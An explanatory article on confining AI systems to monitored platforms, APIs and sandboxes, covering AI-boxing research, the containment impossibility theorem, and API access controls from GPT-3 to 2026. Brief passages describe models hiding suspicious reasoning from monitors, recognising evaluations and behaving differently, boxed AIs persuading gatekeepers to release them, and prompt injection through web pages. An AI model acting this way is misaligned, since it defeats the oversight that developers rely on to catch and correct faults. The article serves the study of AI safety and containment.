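# Confining AI systems to monitored platforms and APIs

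## What it means to confine an AI to monitored platforms

Confining an AI system to monitored platforms means letting it act only through online services and software interfaces that people can watch, limit and change. This is a form of containment, sometimes called boxing or confinement, a family of safety methods that limit what an AI system can affect or learn by controlling its surroundings. Containment differs from alignment, which tries to give a system goals and values that match human intentions. The two can be used together, but containment can still limit a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

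Confinement has become a practical question with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to pursue a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that agents may create files, take actions on the web or hand work to other agents with little or no human oversight. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that chatbots interact only with their users, while agents also deal directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking website. A chatbot's bad advice does no harm until somebody follows it, but an agent may carry out a bad decision itself, such as buying the wrong ticket.

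The core of an agent is its model, a program that turns inputs into outputs. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, explains that publishing the weights allows other people to reuse, modify or adapt the model. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

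Developers who want to keep a say in how people use a model store its weights on servers they control. They offer an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program can send to another. The receiving side can log, limit or refuse these requests. A platform is an online service whose operator decides who may use it, through which interfaces and under what rules. AI companies run platforms, and so do the shops, banks and booking sites that AI agents visit.

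### The path of a request

Suppose a person asks a travel app about the weather in San Francisco, and the app relies on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Tool use with Claude*, an Anthropic guide for programmers, works through a similar case.

The question first reaches the app, whose operator can require an account, limit the number of questions per day, keep a copy of each question or turn the person away. The app then sends the question to Anthropic's API with a list of tools, which are operations that a program outside the model can carry out, such as looking up the weather. The list gives each tool's name and the required format of its inputs.

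An API lets the developer monitor usage, filter inputs and outputs, add human reviewers, and withdraw access from customers who misuse the model, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify the claim that a system is safe, gives the example of a filter that blocks a request for help with a bioweapon but allows a question about the weather.

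Claude has no current weather data, so when asked about the weather in San Francisco, it produces a structured request containing the name of a tool, get_weather, and the location "San Francisco, CA". "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so other code has to read the request and carry it out. The developer can also inspect what preceded the request, including the reasoning that many models write out before answering. But if developers give a model feedback based on its written reasoning, it may learn to hide the suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted result, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

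The structured request goes back to the app, which can then act on it. The app's operator may use an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or actions. A business with many agents may send all their traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint between AI systems and outside services, so that one set of rules and one log cover everything. A person might have to confirm a payment before it goes through, though a weather lookup probably wouldn't need approval.

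*Safety Cases* distinguishes two ways of dealing with a bad action. Runtime filtering blocks the action before it happens. Catch-and-contain lets the system act, then shuts it down if a monitor detects a bad action. Catch-and-contain causes less delay, but it suits only actions whose damage people can repair.

The weather service has its own API, and its owner can log the request, charge for it, slow it down or refuse it. If the service is down, the app can return the error message to Claude, which takes it into account in its answer, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. If the service works, the app sends the result (15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy) to Anthropic's API in a new request that repeats the conversation so far, so one question about the weather passes the developer's checkpoint twice. Claude may then call another tool or write its reply, and both the developer and the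 app can check the reply before the user reads it.

How much control a customer has over an AI's actions depends largely on whose computer runs the tools. Anthropic states that the vast majority of tool-use traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves, so the customer controls whether a requested action is carried out. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A single request from an app can then trigger several searches in a row, and the app's operator usually sees the record only after they have finished.

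How much a tool can do also matters. The get_weather tool can only answer one harmless question, but Anthropic also publishes standard definitions for tools that run typed commands, edit files or control a desktop. Permission to use one of these covers almost anything the computer can do, so an allowlist of tools is little help. The operator needs a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files, services and networks that someone has granted it. The technique comes from ordinary computer security. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, includes a March 2000 definition that gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page and usually could not reach the computer's files or the network.

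### Sealed boxes, monitored platforms and unrestricted access

A model in a sealed box could not have looked up the weather. LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a reference entry on an online forum with a long interest in AI risk, describes boxing as isolating a powerful AI from the world, except for limited communication with a human go-between. The model could have offered only what it had learned in training or what the go-between chose to tell it. Isolation would make AI much less useful, and *Safety Cases* concludes that isolated systems could not automate even half of cognitive tasks, because most require interaction with the world. Companies have mostly connected their models to the outside world instead. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the sealed box as a topic from the days when people could still say that nobody would be foolish enough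 to connect an AI directly to the internet.

Unrestricted access is the opposite extreme. A person downloads an open-weight model, runs it on a private machine, and gives it tools and an internet connection. Nothing passes through the developer's filters or logs. Access is "unrestricted" in the sense that no operator sits between the user and the model, but other services can still limit what the agent does. The weather service can refuse the request, and a bank can refuse a payment.

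*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the capability. So anyone who finds a platform's rules too strict can consider switching to a somewhat weaker open-weight model without rules of that kind.

Unlike a sealed box, a monitored platform lets an AI agent act on the outside world, but only through interfaces that an operator runs. The agent can look up the weather, book a flight or change a database this way. The operator's degree of control varies widely. If the operator logs everything but reads none of it, the platform isn't really monitored. Requiring a person to approve every step restricts the agent nearly as much as a sealed box would.

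### Two different boundaries

"Restricting access" to an AI can mean controlling either of two boundaries. The first, between users and the model, determines who may use the model, for what purposes, and whether they ever obtain a copy of the weights. Structured access, the subject of Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. The second boundary, between the model and the world, determines which files, websites, accounts and machines the model can reach. Sandboxes, allowlists and gateways control this boundary. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* rightly lists structured access and sandboxing as separate measures, since either can exist without the other.

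A hospital, for example, could download an open-weight model and run it on a computer with no network connection. Anyone can download the same model, so there is no boundary around its users, but the hospital's copy can act only on that computer. Conversely, a company might guard its weights closely and check every customer's identity, only for one customer to give the agent full control of a laptop with saved passwords. The company then has a strict boundary on the user's side and almost none on the world's side.

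Limits on users mainly address people who want to do harm with a capable model, while limits on what the model can reach mainly address errors, misaligned goals and hijacking. The two overlap at the API, where one output filter can both keep dangerous text from a user and stop an improper tool call.

A sandboxed AI and the outside world can affect each other, and the outside world's effect on the AI is easy to overlook. Web pages and emails can contain hidden instructions that an agent then follows, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent with read-only access to the web may pick up such an instruction there and use its other permissions to carry it out. A full description of a sandbox therefore has to cover its permeability, meaning how much events inside it can affect the outside world and vice versa.

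### The proposal and its versions

The most ambitious version of the proposal covers developing AI as well as using it. AI systems would work, and developers would improve them, inside infrastructure that people can observe and change. People could then catch mistakes while they are small and correct the technology's direction.

The first reason to confine an AI to monitored platforms is that it is hard to know what a model will do. Casper and colleagues report that some advanced models can recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this awareness in tests of Claude 4.6 that it concluded its results were not reliable evidence of alignment. The systems around a model are easier to examine, because permission lists, spending limits and logs are ordinary software that engineers and auditors can inspect. An operator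 can start an agent with few permissions and add more as its record improves.

Developers can also use that record to decide what to change in the next version of a system, based on the failures people observed in the current one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes monitoring after release among the stages of AI development, and describes it as a process in which developers and governments track a system's performance, gather feedback and make repeated improvements. Casper and colleagues believe that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of agents. If so, a boundary that businesses trust might also increase the amount of useful work that agents do.

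The idea has no single author, and its versions differ in scope. *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, lists an early related idea, constrained deployment, as one of several factors that affect whether misaligned AI systems gain power over people. The others are the speed of AI development, the transparency of the systems, and political and economic coordination among humans.

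Chan and colleagues come closest to a working design. They propose "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with their environments. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, and work on the agent itself to driver training. In a company run largely by agents, human managers would use an oversight layer to intervene in an agent's actions, at least one person would be accountable for each agent, and a rollback mechanism would undo a mistaken change to somebody's pay.

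According to Chan and colleagues, oversight layers and rollbacks help a company even if no one else adopts them, whereas an identity system for agents is useful only if other parties recognise it. Their design covers agents in use and largely leaves out the training of new models. It also does not require agents to stay inside the infrastructure, as stricter versions of the confinement proposal would.

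The companion report to the Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. Casper and colleagues admit that practice is uneven and that some of the principles, especially those for groups of agents, still depend on unfinished research.

In all of these versions, a model that behaves well because it is being observed gives little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. This isn't an argument against confinement while the monitoring continues, but it means that a good record on the platform is a poor reason to end the confinement.

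### Five questions about any boundary

Arrangements that go by the name of monitored access vary widely, and five questions help to compare them.

1. What may cross the boundary? The answer has to cover both directions, and it has to be specific about tools. Permission to query a weather service and permission to run any command are both "tool access".

2. Who watches? Agents can act faster than people can read, and in settings too complex for easy oversight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out. Developers increasingly assign the watching to other AI systems, and Casper and colleagues warn that human operators may then struggle to verify the oversight itself. *Safety Cases* expects monitoring to become difficult once systems are far more capable than humans.

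3. What usefulness is lost? A sealed box gives up most tasks. A platform may cost only a short wait for approval, or it may shut an agent out of the one website that its task requires.

4. Who can change or enforce the rules? The app's operator, the model's developer, the owner of the outside service and a government each control different points on the path. Casper and colleagues conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure. The power to tighten a rule is usually also the power to relax it, and a rule on one platform does not bind a person who runs an open-weight model at home.

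5. Does the boundary govern development as well as use? A company may check every request from its customers and apply looser rules to the models that its own staff use to build the next generation. For this reason Casper and colleagues include among their research priorities secure infrastructure that would make outside authorities aware of internal deployments once these cross regulatory thresholds.

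## The sealed laboratory box and its critics

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) set out to design a sealed box for laboratories that have to test an AI before they know whether it is safe. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs about as well as a human at most cognitive tasks. The paper defines containment as "preventing the AGI from tampering with its environment without authorization" while keeping observations of the system accurate during tests.

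Testing is the main way to find out what a new system can do and what its goals are, but a capable system may already be dangerous during the test, even if it is not hostile. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI trained only to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that raise the score to the largest number the game can store, 2³¹ − 1. The AI would treat such a bug as one more feature of the game, and it would treat a flaw in the surrounding software the same way if exploiting it led to a higher score. They also predict that a system which recognises a test will probably try to pass it, even if it lacks the property the test is meant to measure.

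### Confined programs and oracles

The problem predates concern about AGI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants to be sure that it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. If the program keeps no memory between calls, forbidding it to call any other program is enough to confine it. Lampson called this total isolation "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information.

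Lampson's workable version of confinement lets a program call other programs that the customer trusts, and confines every untrusted program it calls. The customer must also control what the program sends through its remaining channels, including the bill for its services. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a moderately complex system, and blocking the known ones may take a lot of resources. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can instead limit how much information gets out. The leakage problem has since returned on a larger scale in networks of AI agents.

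An AI box differs from Lampson's case because its designers worry about what the program itself might do, whereas Lampson's program had an outside owner who wanted the data.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studies an AI that seems well suited to being kept in a box, an "oracle" that only answers questions. An agent's work consists of effects outside the box, such as a booked flight or a corrected database, so sealing it in removes nearly all of its usefulness. An oracle's work is finished once the answer reaches the reader, and a narrow channel can carry an answer. If engineers ask which of three bridge designs is the strongest, the reply needs less than two bits of information, whereas an agent assigned to build the bridge would have to order steel. Boxing still limits the oracle, since it can't look up a fact that nobody supplied.

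Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous, partly because its answers affect what people do. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) argue in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers. They propose two designs to remove the motive or the means. A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it, so it has nothing to gain from influencing the reader. A low-bandwidth oracle can transmit only a little information, enough to choose between three bridges but not to provide a complete new design.

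Even an honest oracle could do harm. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers and care about them as its users do. If not, it could give a correct answer without warning of what will happen when people act on it. Arbital's reference entry *Oracle* describes a very safe variety that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and adds that nobody can see how to "save the world" with it. Saving the world is a demanding standard, and mathematicians would find such an oracle useful, but the example shows that the safest questions cover only a small part of what people want from AI.

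### A container for testing

Babcock and colleagues wanted to test systems of any kind, including ones that their developers don't understand. Their container is an addition to the software on which an AGI runs, and it has six requirements:

1. The system has no unintended channels for input or output. This rules out internet access, and also information left behind by an earlier test.
2. The system cannot directly control its log files or debugging information, so an engineer who inspects it sees the computation that actually took place.
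3. Reliable checks run throughout the test and shut the system down if something looks wrong. The system can neither remove these "tripwires" nor study them in detail.
4. The same inputs always produce the same result, with all randomness coming from a recorded starting number.
5. After a test, the developers can return the hardware to its original state.
6. Experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware cannot exchange information.

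In a test, the developers might start with clean hardware, record every input and run the system with the tripwires active. If it does something odd, they add measuring instruments and run it again on the same inputs. The behaviour recurs because nothing else has changed, and they can now trace its cause. Afterwards they reset the machine so that nothing from this run affects the next.

Air-gapping, or disconnecting the computer from all networks, is therefore not enough. It removes many channels to the outside world, but it does not ensure that the logs are accurate or the hardware uncompromised. Even accurate logs can be misleading if the system recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

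In 2016, no available software met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues proposed combining existing tools in layers, so that a flaw in one layer would expose only the next, with alarms to alert the developers in time to shut the system down. For a 2017 follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They also expected an AGI to need many linked computers and graphics processors, which these products were not designed for.

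### Light, medium and heavy containment

Developers will not accept every safeguard, so Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures mainly by how much they burden developers. The table combines the definitions from 2016 with the examples from 2017.

| Level | Cost to the developers | Examples | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, comparable to using a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Research groups that don't have an AGI but might build one without noticing at first |
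| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or convenience | Outside supervision in real time, specialised hardware, no build-up of information about the researchers between runs | Teams that may have a human-level system and face competition |
| Heavy | Severe loss of performance or usefulness | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order, computation on encrypted data, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Superintelligent systems |

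Earlier researchers concentrated on heavy containment because they assumed a superintelligent system that could exploit any theoretical weakness. The 2017 guidelines accept that heavy measures are probably impractical in a competitive field, because any team that adopted them would fall behind. Light measures probably wouldn't contain a superintelligence, but they could reduce the risk from weaker systems.

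Tripwires also come in two kinds. A technical tripwire responds to how a program runs, for example if the program has modified itself. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of its plans, such as an intention to deceive the developers. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues thought it too early to design semantic tripwires, because most of the algorithms that an AGI would use did not exist yet. Today's models write out reasoning that a semantic tripwire could check, though it is not a fully reliable record of their plans. The guidelines also mention that developers may switch a tripwire off after enough false alarms.

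The guidelines suggest that developers, who control everything a contained system learns from, could withhold personal details about the researchers, books on psychology and manuals for the software around the system. This has become less practical now that language models train on enormous collections of text that contain a good deal of such material. Babcock and colleagues themselves saw a conflict with value learning, an approach in which an AI learns what people want, since information about human preferences is also useful for manipulating people.

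The people guarding the box are another weakness. In the AI-box role-play, Yudkowsky played a contained AI and won the first two games by persuading the human "gatekeeper" to release it. However, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on boxing, players have generally not published the logs, so outsiders can't judge how much the games prove.

### What the halting problem rules out

Even if the box works perfectly and the tests go well, the developers still have to decide whether to let the system act outside it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no general procedure can make this decision correctly for every program.

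Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this for all programs and inputs. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that has not stopped after a year might still stop the next day.

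Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that a procedure Harm(R, D) exists. For any program R and input D, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running R on D would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. The question is whether T stops when it runs on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions. It first runs T on I in isolation, where T can't affect anyone. It then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that certainly harms people and takes a finite time.
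4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the second instruction and does harm. If T never stops, HaltHarm never gets that far and does no harm. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if and only if T stops on I.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). By step 4, its answer also reveals whether T stops.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

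Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program a computer can run, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Checking such a machine would then mean checking arbitrary programs.

Under the theorem's definition of containment, a control strategy has to stop the machine when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A computer buried in concrete meets the first condition but fails the second, so the theorem doesn't show that a sealed box must leak. It also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless. That checker would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one, provided that its model of harm is right.

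The theorem also does not rule out determining whether a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what it will do. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

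CSER objects to the added assumption too, because engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Researchers in formal verification restrict what software may contain so that they can prove it has a required property. Alfonseca and colleagues answer in their paper that this method works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so limited. An AI that never runs arbitrary code is possible, but many of today's agents write and run code as part of their work. A time limit helps, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit. But this doesn't show what the program's output will do in the world, and CSER concedes that complex systems may be very hard to predict in practice.

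Approximate checks are another possibility. In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they say this only of "total containment" and add that approximate methods could at best make the error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero. The Max Planck Society's publicity piece, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, was less careful. In it, the co-author Iyad Rahwan describes the containment algorithm as "unusable".

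Whether a small error rate is good enough depends on how often the check runs and how bad a mistake would be. If a checker wrongly approves one harmful action in a million, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake over a million harmful attempts is about 63%. An email provider could accept that risk in a spam filter, but it would be unacceptable where a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible.

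### Whether an imperfect box is worth building

Most defenders of boxing do not claim that a box would hold a superintelligence indefinitely. The 2017 guidelines say that containment is "not a long-term solution". Babcock and colleagues want to use it to develop more lasting forms of safety, including value learning and corrigibility, meaning that an AI helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. They doubt that developers would get either right at the first attempt, and a container would let them fail safely.

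Others hope that a boxed AI could help with the next step. In a message to an early mailing list on AI, Bostrom argued that people could ask an oracle questions whose answers make later steps safer. A careless user might ask dangerous questions, but without an oracle that user would presumably have built an unsafe AI that acts directly on the world. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to build a friendly world-changing AI straight away. *how do we align an agi without getting socially engineered*, a post on LessWrong, proposes training an AGI towards alignment inside a box. According to the post, whether this is worth the risk depends on how much researchers learn through the channel, how capable the system is and how secure the box is.

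Yudkowsky argues that every channel that makes a confined AI useful also lets it do things that people don't want. A computer under a dozen metres of concrete is "safe, but useless". Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who is supposed to build new technology from its instructions. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will have to take many steps that she doesn't fully understand, and in effect she becomes the AI's arms and legs. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently smart AI probably could manipulate a wary gatekeeper, but his argument doesn't depend on manipulation, since Alice may follow the instructions simply because that is her job.

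This objection is strongest when the people outside cannot check what they receive. A blueprint for an unfamiliar machine is hard to verify, whereas a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whatever system produced it. So some useful outputs don't require trust in the AI, though not nearly enough to cover what its builders want.

The two sides agree more about superintelligence than their conclusions suggest. They mainly disagree about whether, before superintelligence, there will be systems dangerous enough to need a box but too weak to defeat it. If there are, light and medium containment could prevent accidents and give developers time to react to an alarm, with only a modest burden. These measures can be worthwhile even if the box is imperfect. But Yudkowsky warns against treating success with such systems as evidence about much more capable ones.

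### Work that a seal prevents

For commercial developers, the more immediate objection is that a completely sealed system cannot do much of the work their customers want. A web search, for example, sends a query out and brings unknown text in. The 2016 container also requires a second run to reproduce the first, which may not happen because web pages change.

Running code is easier to contain as long as the program needs only files that are already in the box. But programmers usually want an AI that can download current libraries and test its work with live services. Learning from users is harder still to contain, because the AI must keep information from one session to the next. Lampson wanted a confined program to keep no memory between calls, and Babcock and colleagues wanted to reset the hardware after every test.

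Strict rules may also fail because people get around them. The 2017 guidelines warn that a researcher may reach the limit of what a container allows, then disable something essential to its security to keep working. A developer who wants an AI to search, program or learn from its users is therefore better off deliberately opening a channel and monitoring it.

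## The GPT-3 API and structured access

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers monitored access to GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received. The model's weights stayed on servers that OpenAI controlled. A developer's program sent text to an API and got text back, and a few examples at the start of the text were often enough to show the model what task to do.

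OpenAI had released its previous model, GPT-2, by publishing the weights. In 2019 it worried that people might use GPT-2 to write phishing emails, so it published a small version first and larger ones in stages, looking for misuse after each. It saw no significant misuse and then published the full weights, as OpenAI (2024) recalled in a comment to a US government agency. If serious misuse had appeared later, OpenAI could not have taken the model back.

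OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for releasing GPT-3 through an API instead of open-sourcing it. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so expensive to run that small businesses would have struggled to use the weights. The company could also respond to misuse by changing who had access, which it could not do with an open-source model. Only the last reason is about safety. Since all three favoured the same decision, the release doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if safety and revenue had conflicted.

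### How OpenAI approved applications

Developers had to ask to join a private test, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it went live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the proposed use, how risky and open-ended it was, who the end users would be, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It also cut off products that did too little to prevent misuse by their users.

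Products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt are especially easy to misuse. Developers could reduce the risk by restricting topics, filtering or shortening the output, or having a person check it. According to *Structured access*, OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged uses like writing social media posts case by case. OpenAI did not want developers to build an unrestricted chatbot, but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions.

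A developer could build the mathematics chatbot by placing each user's question below a few sample questions and answers. In Shevlane's example, two requests for mathematical terms get proper answers, and a question about the 1996 US presidential election gets an apology that the chatbot only deals with mathematics. The developer hopes GPT-3 will continue the pattern. OpenAI could see the samples in every request, so it could in theory notice if the developer later removed the restriction.

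By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and the API produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That is about 52,000 words per second, far too many for people to read. OpenAI could review applications before launch, but checks on the generated text had to be mostly automatic.

In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries, though it still reviewed products before launch. It also prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, which shut out some harmless customers. The company hoped to relax such bans as its filters improved.

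Two years of use also showed that OpenAI had partly prepared for the wrong problems. It had especially expected political disinformation, and had limited the length of GPT-3's output because past influence campaigns relied on long misleading articles. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors, many of them with other aims, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. A pilot study found that the length limits had little effect on violations. These findings cover only the misuse that OpenAI detected.

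### Software as information and as a tool

Shevlane used GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, and offered a theory of why an API can control things that selective publication can't. A file of model weights is information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on. It is also a tool that, on a suitable computer, can write an essay or sort social media posts. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild or alter it.

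Before this, AI researchers who worried about misuse had mostly discussed what information to publish or withhold. That approach works for facts. A hospital, for example, can reveal part of a patient's record and keep the rest private. It works badly for instructions and code that have both good and bad uses, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for any purpose.

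Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. Because its replies were often "unethical, biased or offensive", the researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could generate any reply, including offensive ones, and everyone else could generate none. People willing to search for the code were perhaps more responsible on average, but withholding it could not block offensive replies while allowing polite ones.

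The early, smaller versions of GPT-2 were probably worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and anyone who had them could modify them. For this reason, Shevlane classes the staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure. Information is also easy to pass on, so a developer who shares weights with a trusted group can't be sure that no one in the group will share them further.

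### Controls on use, modification and reproduction

An operator that gives people access to a tool has to control how they use it. These controls can be built into the software, as when developers train a model without certain dangerous abilities, or into the procedure for getting access. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who doesn't want a language model to diagnose patients. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, but this would also make the model worse at answering harmless medical questions. Alternatively, the developer could leave the model unchanged, vet customers, and refuse those who want to use it for diagnosis.

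Use controls do little if users can remove them. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to behave in ways its developer had avoided. Someone with the training code and data can repeat the training with different data, or without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. So the developer also needs to control modification and reproduction. The table compares how the controls in *Structured access* work in the two settings.

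| Control | Through an API | On the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Use, in the software (safety training, output filters) | Users can try to get round it but cannot delete it | Users can retrain the model or remove the filter |
| Use, in the procedure (vetting, quotas, forbidden purposes) | The operator can watch requests and close accounts | The developer can choose the first recipients or issue licence keys that expire, but cannot watch what they do |
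| Modification | The operator carries out or refuses each change | The developer can make retraining harder, without a guarantee |
| Reproduction | The operator keeps the weights and training code, and limits queries | Users can study the file and copy parts of it |

Researchers have tried to protect models that run on users' machines. One method adds weights that don't affect normal performance but ruin it if anyone alters them. Another trains a model to work well only with a secret key. Shevlane calls local control "an uphill struggle", but some models have to run locally. A self-driving car, for example, can't depend on a constant internet connection.

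An API also lets the operator revoke access, because every request has to reach the operator's servers and the operator can refuse it. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it without ever contacting the developer again. OpenAI reports that it worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and argues that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. That is true of those two models, though a hacker who loses an account can try to open another.

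An API also gives away some information. Customers can train a new model on the answers they receive, a practice known as model stealing, and quotas only slow this down. Competitors also learn that an ability is achievable just by seeing what the model can do.

### API release in 2026

Most of the GPT-3 arrangement survives in 2026, but operators now concentrate on identities, risk levels and individual requests. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that OpenAI was considering requiring identity checks for organisations that wanted certain new models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some of the company's products and models now require a government-issued identity document, business records or both. A person can verify only one account or organisation.

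OpenAI has also sorted requests by risk since the release of GPT-5. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days. Businesses can attach an identifier to each of their own users, preferably a scrambled version of an email address or account number. OpenAI can then delay an answer while it runs further checks, or block one person without blocking the whole business. It currently blocks individuals for suspicious biological or chemical activity. The identifiers are optional, and a blocked person may open a new account with the business unless it prevents this.

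The leading companies also give some customers more access than others. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This resembles Shevlane's medical diagnosis example, since Anthropic kept the abilities in the model and decides who may use them.

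OpenAI made a similar division for GPT-6 Astra, which it judged able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI limits advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and plans to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Individual members' eligibility depends partly on identity verification and hardware security keys. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it did not refuse are a good reason to have filters and account checks outside the model.

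The API operator now monitors the model as well as the customer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misunderstood its instructions about something consequential, such as deleting data or transferring sensitive files. An action may be complete before the monitor stops the conversation, so OpenAI still recommends human approval for consequential actions.

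The monitor covers requests through OpenAI's Responses API, but it stops a conversation automatically only if the customer uses certain features that let it recognise when a request continues an earlier conversation. Otherwise it can only send an alert. It does not cover the older Chat Completions API. This gap is smaller for Astra, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* specifies that Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, but a customer could still write a program that turns Astra's ordinary text replies into actions.

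OpenAI expects these checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. People who use ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may get a chance to review a flagged action and continue, but in the API a flagged action stops the task.

### Directing development through an API

An API also gives its operator some control over how customers modify a model. Customers may want to fine-tune it, which means training it on additional examples, for instance to make it answer in the style of a particular company. Through an API, the customer supplies the examples and the operator runs the training, so the operator can reject a change on safety or ethical grounds. Shevlane hoped arrangements like this would recover some of the benefits of open-source software.

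The operator can also withdraw access to fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one developer guessed that the company wanted to save money and complained that the decision hurt the main appeal of its services.

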